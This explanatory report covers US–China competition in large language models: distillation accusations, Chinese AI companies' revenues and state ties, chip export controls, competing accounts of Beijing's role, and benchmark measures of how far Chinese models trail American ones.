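# US–China Competition in AI Models and the State's Role in Chinese AI Companies

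## The companies, the models and the terms of the dispute

The United States and China dominate the development of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing share of automated office work. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. Chinese companies are behind, though how far is disputed. They charge much less and often publish their models for anyone to download. The dispute over how they got so close began in January 2025, when the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released its model R1. Nvidia, the American chip designer, then suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

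American officials and AI companies say that Chinese developers copied US models with the Chinese state's backing. Others see private firms competing hard under a chip shortage, and a state that makes use of their success afterwards. Nearly everyone who has supplied evidence has something to gain from one account or the other: the American labs, the Chinese companies and both governments.

### Making and selling a model

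A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares the weights to dials that an algorithm turns during training until the model can predict text and then generate it.

Developers train models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Formally, it minimizes −log *p*, where *p* is that probability. This quantity is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0, so the model is penalized most for confident wrong guesses. After training on trillions of words, the model can continue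 almost any text fluently, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training teaches a pretrained model to answer questions and solve problems. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. The model then makes many attempts at a problem, a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and the algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. People can write the example answers, or a model can generate them, including a model made by another company.

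Most customers use a model through an app or an API rather than running the weights themselves. An API is a paid interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Developers charge for API use by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. A model is closed if its owner's service is the only way to reach it. The owner keeps the weights on private servers and can raise the price, refuse a request or close an account.

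An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Outsiders with enough hardware can alter it and, if the licence allows, sell access to it, and the developer cannot take it back. "Open-source" is a stronger claim that would require the developer to disclose enough code and information for outsiders to study how the model was made. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data. American companies build on Chinese weights. Fortune (2026) reports that users of the US coding start-up Cursor discovered that its Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor had not mentioned at launch. Gordon (2026) reports that Meta trained its Muse Spark model partly on Alibaba's Qwen.

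Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. A minimal case has three steps:

1. A developer sends the teacher a question: a train covers 180 km in 90 minutes, so what is its average speed?
2. The teacher returns a worked answer: 90 minutes is 1.5 hours, and 180 ÷ 1.5 = 120 km/h.
3. The developer adds question and answer to the student's post-training examples, and trains the student until it produces that kind of working itself.

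One such pair has no noticeable effect, but a great many on well-chosen subjects can transfer much of the teacher's skill. The student's developer pays for API calls instead of paying experts. Distillation does not require access to the teacher's weights, so keeping a model closed does not prevent it.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The accusation is about unauthorised distillation, which breaks the teacher model's terms of use or relies on disguised access. US officials call this "adversarial" distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been working together to stop it, according to the Bloomberg explainer *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*.

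### The companies

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Eight Chinese developers, five of them start-ups, matter most to the dispute.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. High-Flyer funded its start in 2023, and the company has only recently begun to turn from a research lab into a business and is preparing to list in Shanghai, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and earns money from its API.

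Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It sells API access and subscriptions, with one tier costing 39 yuan (under $6). The licence on Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell the model as a service to sign a separate commercial agreement with Moonshot.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models and trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas. Washington put it on the "entity list", which restricts its access to American technology, in 2025, according to the Economist article *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* Z.ai used to earn most of its revenue from private installations for clients that included government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. These installations brought in 73.7% of its revenue in 2025 but only 13.5% in the first half of 2026, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a Chinese summary of research by the American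 group Epoch AI. The rest now comes from the API and related services.

MiniMax, also listed in Hong Kong, started with consumer products: the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. But 李 (2026) reports in *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* that its API platform and corporate services made up 63.4% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and that customers outside China accounted for 60.8%. StepFun is the least visible of the five start-ups. It sells API access to its own models, and Meinhardt and colleagues list it among China's AI "tigers", a group of fast-growing young companies that also includes Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax.

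The other three are internet giants that pay for AI out of older businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, has released many of its Qwen models openly and earns money by renting out cloud computing to run AI. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, has argued that open models increase demand for that computing. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, keeps its models mostly closed. Its chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. According to AI Frontiers' *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, Doubao has been free since launch because ByteDance makes its money from API sales and its other services. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, earns its money mainly from games and advertising and sells AI through its cloud. In mid-July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models from many developers, all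 came from Chinese companies, including Tencent, according to Fortune (2026).

On the American side, OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) sell subscriptions and API access to closed models. Google can also fund its Gemini models with revenue from advertising and cloud computing. OpenAI and Google both offer open-weight model families but keep their best systems closed. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, did much to popularise open weights with Llama in 2023.

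The two sides differ greatly in size. The table gives estimates of annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Rhodium Group, a US research firm, and Epoch AI published these estimates in autumn 2026. Neither source gives a figure for Tencent or StepFun.

| Developer | Models | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | about $65 billion |
| OpenAI | GPT | about $40 billion |
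| ByteDance | Doubao | about $4 billion |
| Alibaba | Qwen | about $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | GLM | about $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | about $1 billion |
| MiniMax | MiniMax, Hailuo | about $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | $0.5 billion (Rhodium) to $1 billion (Epoch AI) |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access and leave out what AI adds to their advertising and cloud businesses, so they understate the models' value to both companies.

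### Chips and export controls

Training a model and answering its users both take an immense amount of computation, which runs on specialised chips. Nvidia designs the best ones. A developer short of chips trains smaller models or runs fewer experiments, and turns customers away. Moonshot, for example, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

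Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell, or give access to, advanced chips. Washington imposed the main ones on China in October 2022, covering the most powerful training chips and the machines that make them. They initially did less damage than Chinese developers had feared, which the Carnegie Endowment attributes to Chinese stockpiling and to Nvidia designing new chips that stayed within the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, has since widened them, "albeit in fits and starts", as the law firm Morrison Foerster puts it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

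The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the best, on condition that the chips passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing then admitted the chips only case by case. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping, after selling China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in a single quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

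That leaves Chinese companies with domestic chips and rented ones. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by wiring thousands of them together; the system it showed in Shanghai in July 2026 has 8,192. But Epoch AI read more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies and found that they still rely on Nvidia while they explore domestic alternatives. For the largest training runs, they mostly use recent Nvidia hardware through offshore partners, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Supporters of tighter controls in Congress regarded such renting as a loophole because the rules covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. A BIS rule of November 2026 now restricts it.

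Rhodium Group argues in *Examining China's AI Financing* that tight finances, as well as a lack of chips, limit China's build-out of AI infrastructure. It puts Chinese spending on that infrastructure in 2026 at $139 billion, against roughly $800 billion for American data centres.

### Five kinds of state tie

Words like "state-backed" can describe at least five relations between a government and a company: the government owns all or part of it, finances it, regulates it, buys from it (including for the military), or directs what it does. Examples with hypothetical companies make these relations easier to tell apart.

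If the city of Hefei owned 8% of a model developer and appointed one of its seven directors, that would be ownership. The city could read the accounts and argue its case, but the other six directors could outvote its appointee on what to train next. The Carnegie Endowment records that state entities acquired some board seats at Chinese technology companies during the regulatory crackdown of 2020 to 2022.

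A developer in Chengdu that has a loan from a state bank and a grant from the province is receiving state finance. This support shows that officials want an AI industry, but not whether they have any say in how the company builds its models. Much of the state's money goes through government guidance funds, which use it to steer capital into favoured industries. A fund that buys voting shares also creates an ownership tie. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese authorities set up an average of 238 government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. Public money spread that widely will reach many companies that no official supervises closely.

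A third developer, in Guangzhou, must register its algorithms with the internet regulator and filter its chatbot's answers on forbidden subjects, as must its competitors. The rules on what chatbots may tell the public do not determine whose models a company copies or whether it releases its own for free.

A developer in Wuhan sells a document-search system to a military hospital, which makes the army a customer. A large enough buyer can influence a company's whole product line, but it may also buy an existing product. Companies can also decline such work. Z.ai shrank its private-installation business because each contract cost too much to deliver and maintain.

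The strongest tie is state direction, in which the state decides what a company builds, copies or releases. An example would be a Shenzhen developer publishing a model's weights because a ministry told it to, when its managers had meant to keep the model closed and sell it.

The Hefei, Chengdu, Guangzhou and Wuhan companies could all have made every such decision for commercial reasons. But the more ties a company has to the government, the easier it is to direct, because an official whose colleagues control its shares, loan and operating licence may never need to issue a formal order. Showing that the government did direct a company takes separate evidence, such as an instruction, a witness, or a decision that otherwise makes no business sense. The lack of a published instruction does little to show that a company acted independently, because governments can keep instructions secret.

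### Timeline

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- February 2026: US labs publish accusations that Chinese developers distilled their models without permission.
- April 2026: The White House issues a memo on the distillation of American models.
- June 2026: DeepSeek raises money in a state-backed funding round.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3 on the 17th and releases its weights on the 27th.
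- September 2026: Three US security agencies issue a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies.
- November 2026: The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect on the 19th.

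## Three accounts of what Chinese AI developers are doing

People who reject the charge of state-backed copying disagree about the state's role. Some think competition alone explains the cheap, open Chinese models, while others think the firms began the effort and Beijing now plays a growing role in it.

Few people hold any of these accounts in full. The strongest version of each combines claims from different people, several of whom reject a premise that the whole argument needs.

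### A state-backed campaign

1. Chinese developers collect the outputs of American models on an industrial scale, hiding who they are and breaking the providers' terms of use.
2. This copying is the core of how they build models. It spares them much of the research, computing power and electricity that the originals took.
3. They then publish the weights or sell access for very little. Most office work does not need the best model, so customers leave the American labs, which lose the revenue that would have paid for their next models.
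4. The Chinese state knows of the copying and encourages it, helps to fund the companies, and puts the models to military and security use.
5. Therefore the copying and the giving away belong to one state-backed campaign, which strengthens China and weakens the companies it copies from.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is the best-known advocate of the first premise. He argued in April 2026 that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" that rest on malicious copying, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also expected the abilities of such models to fade as American labs got better at detecting distillation. That would follow only if the companies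 depended heavily on distillation.

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, though CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew. Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026) reports that the same statement praised "legitimate AI distillation" and open-weight models. So Kratsios objects to how Moonshot got its training data, and does not treat publishing the weights as an offence in itself. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let Washington punish particular Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models.

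The second premise comes from the joint advisory of 8 September 2026. In it the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation campaigns that form "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies called this a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). In its summary, which appears in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the NSA added that better models improve China's military and cyberattack capabilities.

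The agencies were more careful about the state's role, using the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a weaker connection than any of the five state ties. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred this awareness and gave no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. CyberScoop summarises their position as tacit encouragement without direction.

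AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, similarly found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. One US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

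In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), the Washington think tank SCSP (the Special Competitive Studies Project) tries to connect the copying with state use. In its account, a developer sends questions through a "transfer station", an intermediary that hides their origin, and trains a student model on the answers. Others then reuse the student model, including in state systems. SCSP presents this as a general mechanism and does not claim to have traced every model through it. It documents state use and research for DeepSeek and Qwen but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot, and it concedes that benchmark scores cannot distinguish copying from genuine Chinese engineering.

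Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* adds that some Chinese researchers working on distilling Western models have ties to the People's Liberation Army, and that developers are building distilled models for surveillance, public security and cyber operations. This is decent evidence that the state exploits distillation, but it does not show that DeepSeek or Moonshot copied anything on the state's behalf.

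None of these sources describes a plan to ruin American labs. The strongest claim about intent comes from a March 2026 staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, quote the paper as calling China's open-source strategy "a coherent doctrine", not just an adaptation to chip controls. But as they summarise it, the doctrine is to spread open models through Chinese factories and logistics and use the resulting data to improve the models. A government could want this without caring how it affects American labs.

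### The comparison with dumping

In trade disputes, dumping usually means selling goods abroad for less than they cost to make or less than they sell for at home. In summer 2025 the start-up founder bturtel, in *Flooding the AI Frontier*, compared open models to the cheap goods with which China came to dominate manufacturing. bturtel argued that Chinese subsidies let manufacturers sell at a loss, at prices foreign factories could not match. In this account, China ended up with 80% of the solar supply chain and over 70% of electric vehicle production, while the United States lost factories and the skills and suppliers it would need to start again.

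Free models could do the same to AI labs. Investors have little reason to put billions into a model if someone might release a better one for free tomorrow. Engineers who might have learned to train models from scratch would instead learn to adapt Chinese ones.

The threat to revenue is plausible. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports one AI investor's guess that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and that the remaining 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubts that copying explains China's progress, but he thinks cheap Chinese models challenge the American labs' business logic. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), he likens them to the Chinese products that took market share from American carmakers and electronics companies.

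The rest of the comparison is weaker. A company that dumps goods to destroy its competitors needs to raise prices afterwards, but a developer cannot raise the price of weights that people have already downloaded. It could keep its next model closed, but bturtel points out that customers could leave, since switching models can mean changing a single setting in a program. Chinese developers also earn nothing when American hosts run their models. Several American companies can fund AI research from their other businesses, however small their AI profits become. bturtel thinks free models make things harder for American labs "whether intentional or not", but doubts that they could do as much damage as cheap manufacturing did.

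The history of solar panels does not prove a plan either. Kotasthane and colleagues instead argue that official signals and cheap capital led Chinese makers of solar panels and electric cars to build far too much capacity, and prices collapsed. The effect on foreign competitors is much the same whether or not the state planned it. One can therefore accept that Chinese models will hurt American labs, as Chinese panels hurt American factories, and still deny that anyone in Beijing intended it.

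### Competing firms

1. Chinese companies entered the market late. OpenAI had already launched ChatGPT, and few customers would pay full price for a closed model that was second best.
2. American export controls keep them short of good chips. They have to build efficient models, and they cannot serve everyone who wants to use them.
3. They have many domestic rivals, some of which can afford to give AI away, and the price war leaves little profit at home.
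4. Publishing weights suits a company in that position. It gains users and a reputation abroad, other people's data centres run its models, and it can learn from what its rivals publish.
5. Distillation, which developers everywhere practise, helps. But no company gets close to the frontier without strong engineering of its own.
6. Therefore these companies would have produced cheap, open models without any plan from Beijing.

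Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted*, a commentary for Fortune, come closest to holding all of these views. They argue that American chip controls forced open release, which was "not the result of some grand strategy". They answer the dumping charge by saying that open models make money because most users would rather pay a host than run the hardware themselves. That is true, but the host is often an American company such as Groq or Fireworks, so the money may not reach the Chinese developer. They mention the distillation accusation but move on to chip controls without saying whether the labs did it.

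A year earlier, Shao had given a fuller version in *China and the US are Running a Different AI Race*, published in Shao's newsletter, aiproem. It covers capital and distribution as well as the shortage of chips. Chinese start-ups had little venture capital, and two of them, Baichuan and Zhipu (now Z.ai), published strong models partly to persuade Alibaba or Tencent to invest. Chinese consumers also use few apps, so a model spreads fastest by being built into a tech giant's product, such as WeChat, and a free model is easy to add.

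A later statement by Xi Jinping undercuts that article's claim that the Chinese government "doesn't particularly care" about the open-source strategy in itself. Scientific American reports that in July 2026 he called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai.

Other writers support individual premises of the argument. According to the Stanford HAI study *Beyond DeepSeek*, Chinese labs scrambled to respond to ChatGPT, and many first built on Meta's open Llama. A June 2026 commentary in Fortune points to tighter capital, limited computing power and less profit available at home. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, published in Kevin Xu's newsletter interconnect, describes Chinese labs as competing more fiercely with one another than with American labs.

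Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese company 01.AI and once ran Google China, says of Chinese labs in Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share." He compares the labs to a study group whose members don't arrange to meet but build on what the others release. This explains why the companies share, but not what Beijing wants from them.

The best systematic evidence that private companies lead comes from a government registry, where developers must file their public-facing AI services. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, examined more than 6,000 of the filings and found that private companies had dominated both development and deployment since 2023. State bodies mostly built infrastructure and narrow tools, such as a university's model for civil engineers.

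But Qian also found local governments using public money to compete for AI companies. Shanghai's Xuhui district, for instance, raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000). Qian calls the system a hybrid, shaped by neither central planning nor market forces alone, and describes one influx of developers in mid-2023 as "possibly state-coordinated".

The registry records families of models but largely misses new versions, and it leaves out military and purely internal systems. A private company's filing also looks the same whether the idea came from its founder or from an official. Qian's analysis makes a tightly run national programme seem less likely, but it does not address distillation or explain why companies publish their weights.

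Chan belongs only partly in this camp. Chan argues that the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is too narrow for distillation alone to explain, and that China has put a lot of talent and resources into AI. But Chan also calls distillation an important problem, speaks of "China's open source strategy" and describes AI as a contest between nations. In Scientific American, Chan said that limited computing power makes open weights more attractive but does not fully explain them. Kotasthane and colleagues are more sceptical of the computing power explanation, noting that Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese company and is also the most prolific publisher of weights.

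Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that most Chinese progress is unlikely to come from stealing or distilling, since about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. This gives some support to the fifth premise, but skilled researchers can also copy, and are probably better at it than less skilled ones.

### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government agrees that its companies are simply competing, and accuses the United States of a double standard. On 9 September 2026, the day after the advisory, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones. The spokesperson said that it was a double standard to describe distillation as an attack, and that the advisory reflected Washington's pursuit of "a monopoly over computing power". The spokesperson added that China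 would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported the reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the claims in the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026). An article from Fudan University in Shanghai makes the same case, arguing that Washington is tightening technology controls in the name of distillation because it is uneasy about China's open models.

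Most of this misses the charge, which is about unauthorised distillation. Kratsios and the three agencies also accept that the technique itself is legitimate.

China's Ministry of Commerce would have a better case for a double standard on copyright than on distillation. Many US companies have distilled Chinese models, according to its statement of 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). If so, they may well have had permission, because most of the best Chinese models come with very permissive licences, interconnect notes, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors. On copyright, American AI companies face lawsuits from authors and media organisations who accuse them of training on protected work illegally, CyberScoop points out.

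The Chinese Ministry of Commerce also makes one factual argument in its July statement. It accuses Washington of ignoring how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. Presumably the ministry means that a developer needs time to collect a model's answers and train on them. The short gap is evidence against the copying of any one new model, but it matters much less if a developer has been collecting answers from a series of American models for two years, as the agencies allege.

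Chinese officials have sounded more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters in an investigation carried by AsiaOne. They made no concrete commitments.

### A state that follows

1. Private companies built the models and chose to publish them. There is no evidence that the party-state had a part in DeepSeek's breakthrough.
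2. The worldwide response to DeepSeek's R1 showed officials that open models could win China prestige and influence.
3. Beijing then took up open models in its diplomacy and industrial policy. Cheap state-influenced capital also lets companies absorb costs that the market alone might not cover.
4. Beijing will support open release only while it is useful, and will find it easier to restrict once fewer companies are left.
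5. Therefore the companies' choices explain how the wave of open models began, and the state's interests will increasingly decide how long it lasts.

This idea comes from Kotasthane and colleagues at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. They write that Beijing sees the geopolitical use of open models and "amplifies it without having initiated it". They use the idea to reconcile two of their five explanations for open release, one of which assumes a deliberate geopolitical strategy and the other only overinvestment. It is a hypothesis about the order of events, and they do not try to prove it.

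Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* similarly concludes that the government adopted open source when the approach already had international influence, and that the leadership will decide what role to play in it.

The account is stronger because it covers only the decision to give good models away, where Beijing may have followed rather than led. Beijing has hardly been a follower in AI generally. It launched a comprehensive AI development plan five years before ChatGPT, as the Stanford HAI study mentions, and Kotasthane and colleagues date its heavy investment in semiconductors to 2014.

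This account may be too flexible. Evidence of commercial motives fits its beginning and evidence of state support fits its later stages, so almost any finding can seem to confirm it. The timing of state involvement could still refute it. An official instruction before January 2025 to publish weights, or funding before then that was conditional on publishing them, would count heavily against it.

Kotasthane and colleagues also expect Beijing to begin restricting open models around late 2028, perhaps by delaying releases abroad or requiring licences for the most capable ones. They think the number of companies matters a great deal, because Beijing can coordinate five firms but not seven hundred.

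### Who gains from which account

The American labs hold much of the evidence of copying, because they keep the records of who used their models. They would also profit if Washington restricted cheaper competitors. CyberScoop reports that they have pressed policymakers to make copying harder. Shao and Graylin suggest that the only real reason to ban open models may be to protect the labs' business. The labs' financial interest doesn't make their evidence false, but it is a reason to want someone else to check the numbers. SCSP's counts of Claude exchanges come from Anthropic, and SCSP labels them as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

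People on the other side also have financial interests. Nearly 200 American start-ups urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, says American companies should "absolutely" use them. Lee's 01.AI builds business systems on DeepSeek, according to Qian. The Chinese companies want to avoid sanctions, and those selling shares will get a higher price if investors see them as inventors rather than copyists. bturtel, by contrast, argues against self-interest, because the start-up bturtel founded benefits from the models the essay warns about.

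*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Washington as split into two camps. One wants to restrict or ban Chinese models, citing theft among other dangers. The other relies on the models and insists that nothing improper happened. Fedasiuk sides with neither, arguing that Chinese labs did commit systematic fraud and that Washington should be ready to sanction them for it. But he also argues that distillation explains less of their progress than many officials would like to believe, and that stopping it would "slow, not stop" them.

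### Five questions that separate the accounts

Fedasiuk's position is possible because the disputed facts are largely independent. For example, if Moonshot did copy Fable, that would not show that an official asked it to, and if a state fund does own part of DeepSeek, that would not explain why DeepSeek publishes its weights. The accounts differ on five questions of fact, and the table lists the evidence one would expect under each account. The account in which the state follows has no firm prediction of its own on the first two questions.

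| Question | A state-backed campaign | Competing firms | A state that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far behind are Chinese models? | They trail each American advance, seldom lead, and fall back when labs block access | The gap depends mainly on chips, money and talent, and Chinese models sometimes lead in particular skills | Compatible with either pattern |
| How much did distillation contribute? | Most of the recent progress | A useful shortcut; without it, progress slows but continues | Lower costs, alongside more efficient model designs |
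| Why do companies publish weights? | To take revenue from American labs, even when selling a closed model would pay better | To win users and reputation; a company with a clear lead starts to close its models | For commercial reasons at first, then with growing official encouragement |
| Who owns and funds the companies? | State investors arrive early and gain influence over decisions | Founders and private investors keep control, and public money is scattered | State money arrives mostly after a company has succeeded |
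| What can the state order, and what has it ordered? | Officials guide copying and release, openly or through informal pressure | Officials regulate content but leave copying and release to managers | Officials have the power but gave few orders at first, and they intervene more as open models gain value |

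## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

Nearly everyone who measures the gap between the best American and Chinese models finds the American ones ahead. Published estimates of the gap range from under 3% to more than half a year, depending on whether they compare scores on shared tests, months of delay, the cost of a task, or computing power.

### Scores on shared tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Two models' scores on the same benchmark are easy to compare, but percentage gaps are harder to compare. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at about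 3% in October. These figures don't form a series, because each percentage depends on which tests are included and where the scale starts.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a more careful attempt. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. It assumes that a model with capability *C* gets roughly this score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

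Here the slope *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using the many cases where several models were scored on the same benchmarks. Doing well on a hard benchmark raises a model's estimated capability more than doing well on an easy one.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50% and one at 155 would score 73%. A model at 165 would score 95% and one at 170 would score 98%. The same five-point difference in capability changes the score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the test but by 3 near the top, which is why old, easy benchmarks make models look equally capable.

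Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary scale, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its zero has no meaning, so percentage differences between scores are not meaningful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 157.3, which puts K3 3% behind, but adding 1,000 to every score would cut that to 0.4% without changing either model. The 3% figure also understates the gap. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could handle, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

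*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing between ECI scores comes from modelling assumptions, much as with IQ. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, the ECI may understate how far they trail American ones.

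With those cautions, the index shows that the gap has narrowed, widened and narrowed again. SCSP estimated from Epoch's chart that it was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 by November 2025. In later Epoch AI scores, it was almost 11 points in April 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and about 5 in July, after Kimi K3 came out. For the July comparison, SCSP gives scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for K3.

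| Model | Developer | Released (2026) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9 July | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 2 August | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | DeepSeek | 13 August | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |

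These scores end in August 2026, before the release of the newest American models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. An index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis covers some more recent releases. MiniMax's M4, from December 2026, scores 47 on it, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59, according to 快科技's *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026). This 12-point gap can't be compared with the 5-point gap above, which is measured in ECI points.

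M4 scored much higher than MiniMax's previous model, which scored 19, but all eleven models ranked above it are closed, according to 有机大橘子 (2026) in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*. Paul (2026) reports in *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware* that MiniMax acknowledges a gap to the leading closed models abroad. Because this admission works against the company's sales pitch, it is better evidence than most of its benchmark charts.

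An overall score also doesn't show which tasks each model is better at. IT之家 reports that M4 scored 33% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25% on a test of changes to whole code repositories. Kimi led M4 by 68% to 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work at a computer's command line.

### Months of delay

A delay in months is easier to grasp than index points, but there are several ways to work it out. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. For a gap of 5 points:

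5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

This assumes steady progress. The alternative is to ask when American models were as good as Kimi K3 is now. No American model has exactly K3's score, so one has to pick the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a line fitted through all of them. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the line, because the other two under- or overestimate the delay. Applied to Epoch's scores and dates, the methods give these answers:

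| Method | Kimi K3's delay |
|---|---|
| Points divided by the yearly rate | 4.3 months |
| Since the US model just above it (GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026) | 4.4 months |
| Since the US model just below it (GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026) | 5.3 months |
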